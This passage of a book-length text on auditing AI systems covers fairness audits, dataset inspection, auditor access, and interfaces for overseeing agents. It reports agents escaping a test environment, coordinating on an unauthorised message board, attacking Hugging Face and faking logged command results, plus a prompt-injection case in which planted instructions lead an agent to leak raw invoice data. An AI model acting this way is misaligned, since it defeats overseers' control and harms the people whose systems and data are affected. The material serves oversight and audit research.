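Journalists at Lighthouse Reports got much closer to a complete system. From 2017 to 2021, the city of Rotterdam used a machine learning model to decide which of its 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The model combined 500 small decision trees and used 315 facts about each person. Investigations could include home visits, where officials reportedly counted toothbrushes.

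*Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes the team's nearly two years of freedom-of-information requests. The city first handed over the training code, the list of inputs and its own evaluations, and eventually the model file. It refused to release the training data for privacy reasons and instead sent a web page with charts of each input. The page's source code contained the real records, without names. The city said this should not have happened.

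The team then made two copies of the data, identical except that everyone was a man in one and a woman in the other, and scored both. This is a metamorphic test in which changing a person's gender must not change the score, but it did. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to fall in the high-risk group, which the city defined as the top 10% of scores.

Comparing real groups can give a different result from changing one characteristic at a time. Parents were over-represented in the high-risk group by a factor of 1.7, but when the team changed only whether people had a child, the factor was 1.09. Most of the gap therefore came from other characteristics that tend to go with being a parent. An inspector who compared only the real groups could have overestimated the effect of parenthood itself.

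Changing one fact at a time can also create unlikely profiles, such as a pensioner with a toddler. The team repeated the tests on artificial records designed to resemble the real data and got mostly similar results. The city accepted the findings and said it had reached similar conclusions itself.

The code alone would have shown how the city trained its model, but not the scores the model produced. Black-box access would have been enough for the gender test if the city had also supplied realistic profiles. The team needed the training data to see how poorly some groups were represented in it. The team never received the outcome of each past investigation, so it couldn't establish whether the groups the model flagged broke the rules more often, or whether the model made more mistakes about some groups than others.

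The code also contained a test for bias by gender, age, neighbourhood and relationship status. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) reports that the city never ran this test but did run similar ones, which found that some groups were over-represented. An auditor who finds a test in the code should therefore ask for its dated results.

### A data inspection in order

**Origin and consent.** The inspector asks who collected each part of the data, for what purpose, and whether the people in it consented to its use or the law allows that use without their consent. A datasheet should contain the answers, and she can check them by tracing a few dozen records to their source.

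Harmful material can go unnoticed in an open dataset when nobody inspects it thoroughly, as happened with LAION-5B. The German non-profit LAION released this list of more than five billion links to web images, with their captions, in 2022, and developers used parts of it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list included links to images of child sexual abuse.

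Thiel couldn't lawfully browse for such pictures, so he used the "unsafe" ratings that LAION's software had given the images, and had suspicious entries compared with digital fingerprints of images already known to child-protection organisations. He identified 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations confirmed many of them. Fingerprints detect only known images, so the true number was probably higher.

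LAION withdrew the dataset and published a cleaned version in August 2024. It couldn't recall the copies people had already downloaded or remove the images' influence from trained models. Publishing the dataset spread the links, but it also let an outsider find them. Few outsiders can check the private datasets used to train most commercial models.

**Coverage of groups.** The inspector compares each group's share of the training data with its share of the people the system will be used on. About 7% of Rotterdam's welfare recipients were under 27, so the training data, which covered 12,707 people, should have included about 880 from that age group, but it included only 52. Age was also the model's most important input, and young people received higher scores.

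How people got into the data also matters. About half of the people in Rotterdam's records had broken a rule, compared with about 21% in a random sample. Many were in the records because of an anonymous tip or a targeted check, so the model may have learned whom neighbours and officials suspected. The bank's records of past loans are also selective.

**Label errors.** A label is the answer the model learns to predict, such as "defaulted". The inspector can draw 200 records at random, compare each label with the original documents, and estimate the error rate from the mismatches. She also has to find out what the label covers. In Rotterdam, the fraud label covered both honest mistakes on forms and deliberate cheating.

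People inspecting a system should be just as skeptical of its input data. Rotterdam's system converted any comment by a caseworker to 1 and a blank to 0, so "shows desire to achieve results" had the same effect as "shows no desire to achieve results". About half the people had a 0 for their native language, and the city didn't know what the 0 meant.

**Stand-ins for protected traits.** Inputs other than postcode can also reveal ethnicity. The inspector can train a simple model to predict the trait from the remaining inputs. If its predictions are much better than guessing, the lending model could use the same pattern. Rotterdam's model had no input for ethnicity but about 20 concerning language. When Braun and colleagues set all of these to poor Dutch for everyone, people were about 2.2 times as likely to be flagged as when all were set to good Dutch. If one of these inputs were removed,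 the others could still act as stand-ins for ethnicity.

**Overlap between training and test data.** A model can look more accurate than it is if some of its test data was also used to train it. Suppose 1,500 of the 10,000 people in the bank's test data also appear in the training data, perhaps because they renewed a loan. If the model is right about 98% of them and 88% of the others, the bank will report 89.5%, although 88% is the better estimate of its accuracy on new applicants. Searching for identical rows won't find someone whose income changed between loans, so the inspector should also check whether the same person appears in both sets.

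### Tracing an output to its training text

With a large language model, nobody can read the training data from beginning to end. The Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the training data of its OLMo models, released a search tool called OLMoTrace in April 2025. It works in three steps:

1. Find the passages in a model's answer that also appear, word for word, in the training data.
2. Keep the long and unusual ones, since phrases such as "on the other hand" match millions of documents.
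3. Show the documents that contain them, with the most relevant first.

A reader who doubts a date in an answer can open the matching documents and check whether one gives that date and looks reliable. She can also find out that a sentence that seemed original is a copy.

A match doesn't prove that the document caused the answer, because the model might have written the same words without it. The tool also misses ideas that the model learned in one wording and expressed in another. The bank would learn little from it about why the summary described a steady income as "irregular", since the word is common and the likely cause is an association the model picked up from many texts. Other methods try to estimate how much each training example affected an output, but for large models they need a lot of computation and give only approximate results. All of these methods need access to the training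 data, which most providers don't give.

### Reasons to limit access

Publishing a bank's loan records to prove that it treats borrowers fairly would harm the borrowers by exposing their debts. Code may contain trade secrets, and publishing it may help people cheat. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a tax office that reveals which details on a return trigger an audit. These are good reasons to choose carefully who sees what, but they don't justify refusing every inspector, as the New York laboratory did.

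One remedy is a secure room, where inspectors work on a computer they can't copy from. They must be able to run the program there, because with only paper notes they can read thresholds but can't rerun a case. Reviewers of TrueAllele, a commercial rival to FST, at first had to take notes on paper, according to The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021). They later won an electronic copy that they could run and test.

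Remote queries let an inspector study data that stay with the provider. She sends a question or a small program, the provider runs it, and she receives only totals. The EU's AI Act lets authorities examine datasets remotely where appropriate. Totals can still reveal facts about individuals. If one query shows that 41 borrowers in a village defaulted, and the same query without one named woman shows 40, the inspector learns that the woman defaulted.

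Providers can prevent this by refusing to report small numbers or by adding a little random noise to each answer. But an inspector checking coverage is looking for small numbers. If the system hides every count below ten, she can't tell whether the training data contain nine self-employed borrowers or none. She may need a trusted person on the provider's side to look for her.

Confidentiality can also prevent people harmed by a fault from learning about it. Judge Caproni's first order let one defendant's experts read FST's code but, ProPublica reported, barred them from sharing or discussing it. People convicted in other cases could not learn what the experts found until she lifted the order. An access agreement should therefore state whom the inspectors must tell if they find a fault, including people who took no part in the inspection.

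## Setting the access of outside auditors

An outside auditor can examine only what the company lets her examine. Before she starts, she and the company have to agree on what kind of access she gets, how many queries she can run, how much computing power and time she has, and who controls what she publishes. If a regulator requires audits but doesn't set these terms in its rules, the companies will set them.

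### Whether outputs are enough

*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need to do more than send a system inputs and read its outputs. An auditor with only black-box access can test only the inputs she thinks of, so a fault with an unusual trigger may never appear. When she finds a fault, the outputs don't show what caused it, and she can't tell whether the provider's repair removed the cause or only hid it from her tests. She also has to trust that the outputs come from the model the provider uses in practice.

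*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an exercise in which greater access helped. A team with a language model's weights and training data uncovered the model's hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. In AuditBench, however, the most successful tools needed no access to activations. The value of access probably depends on what the auditor is looking for.

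Companies have real reasons to refuse auditors access, which may expose trade secrets or personal information. According to Goyal and colleagues, people can use even ordinary queries to work out a model's characteristics, extract its training data or train an imitation. Anyone who copies the weights has the model itself, and the company can't take it back. These risks are good reasons to control where and how auditors work, but weaker reasons to show them only outputs, because a secure room can prevent copying, although auditors could still remember trade secrets they saw there.

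### What access, queries and computing power are worth

Goyal and colleagues measured the three resources together:

1. They chose an audit question whose answer they already knew, so that they could score every attempt.
2. They replaced the auditor with a probe, a small neural network trained to answer that question.
3. They varied what the probe could see. The lowest level was the model's output, and the next added the raw score or word probabilities behind it. Further levels added the activations of hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output, starting with the one nearest the output.
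4. They varied the number of queries and the size of the probe, which stood for computing power.
5. They ran every combination 64 times and drew lines joining the combinations that did equally well, like contour lines on a map.

The first task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on invented data, rewarding some for treating the groups differently and penalising others for it. The probe received between 4 and 100 queries. With a fairly large probe, more queries cut the average error in the estimate by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. A larger probe cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10, and more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

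This makes sense, because the gap is a difference between two averages of outputs. Suppose an auditor draws 50 women and 50 men at random from the bank's past applications, and the model approves about half of each group. The 95% margin of error for the gap is

1.96 × √(0.25/50 + 0.25/50) ≈ 0.20

or 20 percentage points. With 4,800 women and 4,800 men, it falls to 2 points. Reading the model's activations would do little to make up for a small sample.

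The second question was whether a developer had cheated by reporting the model's answer to a different input. A lender could secretly score a similar man's application whenever the auditor submitted a woman's. For each of 1,500 small classifiers, the researchers swapped in a similar input that got the opposite decision with about the same confidence, so the false answer looked plausible.

A probe that saw only the decisions had an AUC of about 0.50, no better than guessing, regardless of its size or how many queries it made. On average, the raw score added 0.08 to the AUC, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. The first layer probably helps because it is closest to the input and keeps traces of what the model really received. After about 100 queries per model, more queries made little difference.

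The third question was whether a language model's reply was a lie. The researchers used four open models with between 24 billion and 72 billion parameters. A reply counted as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer to something it otherwise got right. These are the average AUCs:

| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
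| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Goyal and colleagues describe such trade-offs as an exchange rate. Here, thirty times as many transcripts did not quite make up for one missing hidden layer. The rate varied with the number of transcripts, as the layer added 0.19 with 100 transcripts but only 0.08 with 3,000. Each deeper layer added 0.01 or less on average, so for this task a company gives the auditor nearly as much by revealing one layer as by revealing them all. With 3,000 transcripts, a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

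The rate also depends on the model. With the text alone, the probe reached 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, where extra transcripts could make up for the missing layers. A regulator who based a rule on one model might require too much or too little access for another.

The probes also did not learn to detect lies in general. With the most data and full access, they averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on other kinds, such as a model denying that it knows something. With access to hidden layers, adding training transcripts usually made the results on new kinds of lies slightly worse.

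Regulators should not copy these figures into a rule. The classifiers were small, with five inputs each, and a real auditor doesn't have more than a thousand similar models with known answers to practise on. The probes could not choose their next query based on the last answer, as a person would. "Access" meant activations for a set number of queries, whereas an auditor with the weights can run as many as she likes. The paper's general advice is more useful. It recommends deciding which mix of resources each audit question needs, instead of arguing about access alone.

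### Levels of assurance

Readers of an audit also need to know how far to trust it. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the higher levels, they rely less on the company's statements and examine the whole organisation, including models that only its staff use. At level 4, they could rule out any significant deception by the company.

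The paper recommends level 1, the best of current practice, as a baseline, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Level 2 requires auditors to have more non-public information and to rely less on the company's own statements. Levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet.

An outside auditor's access should match the level of the audit. It can cover a model's internals, its training, the company's allocation of computing power, governance records and staff interviews. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on site under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or an AI system could summarise it for them.

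Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial ties and observe a cooling-off period when moving between audit firms and AI companies. Standard terms would keep companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. A supervisory body, modelled on the one that oversees financial auditors in the United States, could withdraw a bad auditor's accreditation. It is sensible to borrow these safeguards from accounting, but somebody needs the authority to impose them, and in 2026 the terms were still mostly negotiated.

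### The investigation of the OpenAI breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face. OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which should have had no contact with one another, shared an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

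The report is also a rare public record of the terms of such an investigation:

| Matter | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Questions | Seven, on the models, their instructions, actions, reasoning, concealment and collaboration, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI asked for the last one |
| Out of scope | Earlier incidents during training, the later break-in at OpenAI itself, the safeguards, and OpenAI's own investigation and repairs |
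| Models | Free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, but no queries to the research model behind about 95% of the agents, which OpenAI had deactivated |
| Data | More than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning. The investigators had to request data and could not search OpenAI's systems |
| Staff | Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
| Time | Six days on the premises, after an original plan for two |
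| Publication | The investigators could describe the scope and terms in outline. OpenAI could remove any other non-public information |

The four extra days made a large difference. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, it supplied a broader set of 1,196. To check that set, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Any auditor who receives data selected by the company should run a check like this, and the schedule must allow time for it.

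Even a complete log can be wrong. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked the recorded result of at least one command. All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but an auditor can't treat a log as neutral evidence if the system under investigation could tamper with it.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using roughly $400,000 of free credits. It made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. The same problems could arise if AI systems summarise secret material for auditors, as has been proposed. An open model from another developer, running on OpenAI's computers, could have provided a second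 reading without the transcripts leaving the company.

OpenAI limited the public report to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the investigators' private report had more than 100. In return, the public report's first page includes a statement that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. This is useful because readers learn whether an omission matters without seeing the confidential material.

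METR took no payment, but Goyal and colleagues admit they knew that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. They describe their investigation as the only external one into the breach, and add that the breach did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's AI safety law, which covers only narrowly defined "critical safety incidents".

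### Who controls publication

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with the talks who said both companies had sought significant control over publication. Another source said that what a company considers a trade secret may be what a reader needs to judge the risk.

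*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarises the companies' replies. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods, findings and publications, but that new firms needed its approval for their reports until they were familiar with its models. OpenAI denied wanting to approve entire reports. It said that it normally cuts confidential details and that evaluators may tell readers when the cuts are large.

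Auditors who are free to publish do publish criticism. In a review of part of an Anthropic risk report, published in May, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR objected to the small sample in a staff survey that Anthropic had relied on.

A UK House of Commons committee asked for the unredacted text of a later METR report on how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. On 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused, saying the redacted material could help other developers, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

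Byrne's distinction seems right, since keeping a secret from competitors doesn't require keeping it from a public body that can protect it. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach to trade secrets in the phone contract case. Brundage and colleagues also suggest publishing a shortened report while giving the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, regulators.

How much evidence the public needs to see depends on how settled the methods are. If an auditor reports a 3-point gap in refusal rates, with her sample size and margin of error, readers can judge the claim without seeing anyone's application. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra, one of the three investigators of the breach, therefore wants the evidence made public.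 Readers given only a verdict would have to rely on a judgement they can't examine.

### Embedded and independent evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company, often on models that the public can't use. In September 2026, Anthropic named Faculty, an AI firm owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. An independent evaluator works from outside and depends less on the company, but usually has less access.

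The embedded evaluator can ask a follow-up question the same afternoon and notice problems that nobody thought to put in a contract. But the company chooses her and can end the arrangement. Two safeguards against leaks that Reuters describes would make her position harder. If company staff watch her work, their colleagues may speak less frankly to her. Barring her from working at two AI companies at once would stop her from carrying secrets between them, but it would also stop her from comparing them and leave her dependent on one client.

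Another way to prevent leaks is to sort information by how confidential it is. METR (2026) uses six levels. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which company's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename.

Independence is also a matter of degree. METR is funded by donations, but AI companies supply the access and computing credits it uses. METR says in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it offered participants a "silent exit option" and contested fewer redactions because it needs good relations with companies. It sent participants a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval.

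A company can also deny an independent evaluator access to a model. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute.

The results of Goyal and colleagues suggest that many independent auditors with black-box access and enough queries could measure fairness gaps and check one another's results. But investigating suspected cheating, hidden motives and incidents like the OpenAI breach requires people with inside access.

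Outside auditors don't have to depend on the company they inspect. The breach investigators worked on OpenAI's premises without taking its money, and a law could also give evaluators a right of entry and have someone other than the company choose and pay them. As Fortune (2026) described it in August, the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would set up licensed "Independent Verification Organizations". Other American proposals would place government evaluators inside the companies. The companies would then no longer choose those evaluators, but this wouldn't guarantee that the public learns anything. According to Semafor, the Trump administration has told AI companies that it will not publish even the framework for its voluntary reviews of advanced models.

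### What an access agreement should state

Much of this applies to a small audit as well. For the bank's lending model, the bank, the provider and the auditor could sign an agreement with these terms before the work begins:

| Term | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Questions | How far apart are the refusal rates for women and men? Do the answers come from the model in use? The auditor may add questions if she finds something unexpected |
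| Model | Version 3.2, with a fingerprint that matches the running copy. Decisions and raw scores for every query, and the weights in a secure room |
| Queries | At least 10,000 applications, enough to measure the gap to within about 2 percentage points |
| Computing power | The provider pays for the runs. The auditor chooses the software that analyses them |
| Data | The auditor draws her own samples from the logs and training data, and may test whether they are complete |
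| Staff | Private interviews with the developers and loan officers she selects |
| Time | Ten working days, and five more if data arrive late or incomplete. The findings lapse when the provider retrains the model |
| Secrets | A list of protected details, agreed before the audit. The financial supervisor may read the full report |
| Publication | The bank and the provider have ten days to correct facts and request cuts, but no veto. The auditor marks every cut and states whether it affects her conclusions |
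| Disputes | A named outsider decides within a week whether a disputed detail is on the list |
| Independence | A fixed fee, due whatever she finds. She discloses other work for either company and takes no job with them for a year |
| Faults | She reports serious faults to the bank and the supervisor at once, and the bank must tell the applicants they affected |

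## Building the interface for review and intervention

An outside auditor may visit the bank for ten days, but a loan officer oversees its lending model every working day through whatever screen the bank gives her. Suppose another employee supervises an agent that reconciles supplier invoices, writes spreadsheets and sends emails. That employee needs a different screen, because the loan officer makes one decision at a time, while the employee has to follow dozens of mostly routine steps.

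| Design choice | Loan officer's screen | Agent supervisor's screen |
|---|---|---|
| Shown first | The model's inputs beside the applicant's own papers | The original instruction and what the next action would bring about |
| Opens on request | The score and what each fact contributed | The steps, files and screenshots behind each statement |
| Uncertainty | How often past borrowers with this score defaulted, and which inputs are missing | Which requirements the agent has met, broken or left unconfirmed, and what it assumed |
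| When the system asks | At every refusal | Before the work starts and before anything irreversible |
| Ways to step in | Correct an input, overturn, pass to a colleague | Edit the plan, refuse one action, undo, stop |

### A screen for single decisions

Checking everything with equal care can wear people out. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked small groups of computer scientists and psychologists to check an AI system's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the kinds of mistakes the system tended to make, or concentrating on borderline grades. The groups then designed screens on paper. They wanted a clear idea of their role, some insight into how the system decided,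 a meaningful part in the work, and contact with other overseers. The workshops were about what overseers want, so they don't show which approach catches the most mistakes.

The bank can use this to sort the loan officer's queue. A refusal at 595 deserves more of her time than one at 310, and so does any file with a missing or outdated figure. For the applicant with the outdated income, the screen should first show the model's figure of €31,000, its date, and the applicant's latest payslip.

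The screen should show each score beside its default rate and any gaps in the provider's testing, so the officer doesn't have to look them up in the instructions. If the applicant left her income blank, the screen should show "not given" rather than an average filled in by the software.

Accepting and overturning a refusal should take about the same effort. If overturning one requires a written explanation and accepting one takes a single click, a busy officer will soon prefer to accept. The bank could ask for a one-line reason for either decision, and hold the letters until evening so that she can take back a mistake.

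### Committing to a judgement first

If the officer sees the model's advice before she reads the file, she may read it looking for reasons to agree. A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes a person think for herself at the moment of decision. In its best-known form, she commits to a judgement before she sees the advice:

1. The screen shows the file without the score.
2. She records "lend", "refuse" or "unsure", with her main reason.
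3. The screen reveals the score and what contributed to it.
4. If she and the model disagree, she makes the final decision and records why.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend this method and note that it leaves a record for later review. They also describe milder versions, in which the screen lets people choose whether to see the advice at all, or prompts them at a critical moment to say what evidence would change their mind.

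A 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance, so that people follow wrong AI advice less often. In the apartment-price experiments, the drawback of seeing the model's formula also disappeared when people made their own estimates first. Neither result shows that the effect lasts through months of the same routine. According to Mitchell and colleagues, early evidence also suggests that users like systems that use cognitive forcing less, so a bank that chooses its screen by staff satisfaction may reject the one that better reduces over-reliance.

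The loan officer at this bank sees only refusals, so she knows the model's advice before she opens a file. Hiding the score would achieve little unless the bank mixed some accepted applications into her queue, which would mean more work. To limit that work, the bank could do this only for files near the cut-off.

The method is harder to use with an agent, because nobody can form an independent judgement about each of 300 commands. Instead, before the agent starts, the supervisor can write down what it may send, to whom, and what it must leave alone.

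### Approval prompts that show consequences

A written restriction helps only if the person remembers it when it matters and can see that it applies. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an external auditor "summary totals only". Partway through, the agent reads a vendor's note containing planted instructions and copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

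Hossain and colleagues built an approval screen for such cases. It has four features:

- It quotes the user's restriction word for word.
- It names the exact tool, file and recipient, as recorded by separate monitoring software. The agent's own description plays no part.
- It states in one place what the action and the earlier steps add up to. Here, it reports that the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows".
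- It links that statement to the recorded events, which the reviewer can open.

The screen leaves the reviewer to judge whether this breaks the restriction. To trace where a file came from, the monitor assumes that a new file z′ inherits the history L of every file or record z that went into it:

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ L(z₂) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

This is deliberately cautious, because the agent may have read a file without copying anything from it.

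To test the screen, the researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each volunteer one of four interfaces. Each person decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe, which made 960 decisions.

| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
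| Details, the user's instruction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last two interfaces contained the same facts, so comparing them shows the effect of organising those facts. After statistical adjustment, unsafe approvals were 7.9 percentage points lower with the organised screen, but the plausible range runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The organised screen may therefore have made no difference to safety, although people decided faster with it. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each interface. A single statement may be too short to explain such a chain.

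The volunteers saw correct statements, but in practice the monitor has to produce them. In a separate test on 120 violations, it detected 107, missed seven and returned "unknown" for the other six. A reviewer who trusts a mistaken statement could do worse than one who reads the log, and the researchers want the next study to test whether this happens.

Keeping "unknown" separate from "safe" and "unsafe" is a good way to show uncertainty. The monitor was also tested as an automatic gate that blocked both violations and unknowns. For one agent, the gate reduced the share of test runs in which an unsafe action went through from 43.3% to 5.0%, while completed harmless tasks fell only from 104 to 100 out of 120 (83.3%). But when records were incomplete, the agent finished only 76.7% of harmless tasks. Sending the unknown cases to a person and stating what is missing from the record would be better.

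### What opens behind the summary

The full trace has to be available, but few people will read it. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a system of five agents that had to work out which two American presidents were born farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log was 7,230 words long.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) looked for a better way to present a trace. They ran three studies of Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

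In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once with the existing screen, which lists every action the agent takes, summarises groups of actions and shows screenshots. One task was to work out what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Of 12 completed attempts, 10 ended in a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. Participants called the trace long and repetitive.

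The second study compared three summaries of finished tasks: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a text with links to evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognised this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. These figures aren't strictly comparable because each summary came with different tasks. People's explanations are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart draws attention to the agent's steps, but sensible steps can still contain a wrong number.

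For the third study, the researchers combined the checklist with the trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the agent couldn't confirm it, or a red cross if the agent's findings contradicted it. Clicking any item opened the relevant text and screenshot. Each participant judged four answers with this screen and four with the old one.

With the new screen, people who correctly spotted a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 with the old one. But people overall judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new screen and 35 of 48 with the old one, which is no meaningful improvement. When they accepted a wrong answer, they were also more confident with the new screen, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. All these figures are rough because so few people took part, but the higher confidence in wrong answers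 is a bad sign.

The ticks may be part of the reason, because the researchers filled them in by hand from the agent's account. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the screen showed a green tick. Hossain and colleagues took their facts from a recorder that doesn't rely on the agent's reports, and found that people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the organised screen than with the log. We can't prove that the source of the facts explains the different results, because the studies differ in too many other ways. Even so, designers should give a green tick only to what software has independently checked, and mark the rest as "reported by the agent".

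The list of assumptions seems worth keeping. Participants liked it because it revealed choices they hadn't known about, such as whether the family lived in Washington State and so qualified for a discount. For the invoice agent, a useful entry would be "Treated two suppliers with similar names as one company."

### When the system should ask

Half of the requests in the approval study were unsafe. In ordinary work, almost all requests are harmless, so careful reading prevents fewer unsafe approvals per hour. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is unsafe and that people behave as they did in the study. Replacing the short description with the full log would add about 22 seconds to each decision, or about 6 hours per 1,000 requests. It would prevent the approval of 22.5% of unsafe requests, so preventing one unsafe approval would take roughly 28 hours of extra reading. People would also turn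 down about 190 more harmless requests for every unsafe approval they prevented.

Users probably wouldn't keep reading permission requests carefully. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, originally asked for permission before it ran commands or changed files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

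Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers, who believed they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated check that uses a language model to judge each action blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, and did equally well at any point in a session.

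The test took place in an environment built for it, not in people's own projects. It can show that many people approve a plainly dangerous command when they are busy with something else, and it allows a direct comparison with the automated check, but it can't show how often developers would do so at work. They might be more careful there because they know the value of their own files, or less careful because, unlike the testers, they wouldn't expect to be evaluated. The decline over a session comes from comparing different people, since each tester saw one dangerous command. Unless the command's timing was random, testers who had already answered 50 requests when it appeared may simply have been faster clickers. Another limitation is that Anthropic was testing its own product.

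Volunteers in the approval study did much better, refusing 45% of unsafe requests even with the shortest description. But reviewing was their only job, they made just 12 decisions, and unsafe requests were common. An employee who supervises an agent while doing other work is more like Anthropic's testers.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models how asking more often can make oversight worse. If ℓ is the number of requests a reviewer has already handled and C is the number she can handle before she tires, the chance that she catches a dangerous action is

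r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action up to the 25th request, 60% at the 45th and 20% from the 65th onward. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, with the dangerous ones spread evenly among them. If the system asks her about all 100, she misses about 44% of the dangerous ones. Now suppose a filter automatically approves half of the actions, including 10% of the dangerous ones. She reviews only the other 50 and misses about 13% of the dangerous actions among them, so about 22% of all dangerous actions get through, half as many as without the filter.

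Turan ran a similar simulation on 125 actions that a coding agent might take, many of them chosen to be hard to judge. With a reviewer capacity of 25, the safest setting sent 64% of actions to the reviewer and let through 42% of the danger. Sending every action to the reviewer let through 57%. An attacker can exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. If the filter is so strict that it sends the reviewer 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions produce 44 requests, and the attack succeeds about 40% of the time. If the filter sends 26%, the reviewer gets only 13 requests, and the attack fails.

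No people took part in the simulation, and its result follows largely from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. The formula also starts with a perfect reviewer, whereas Anthropic's testers caught only 17% when fresh. The direction of the result is plausible, but the 64% figure isn't reliable enough to use in a product.

The bank could let the invoice agent read files and draft spreadsheets without asking, and have it stop before it emails anyone outside the bank, pays money or deletes a record. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies also preferred to answer several clarifying questions in one interruption.

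### Editing, undoing and stopping

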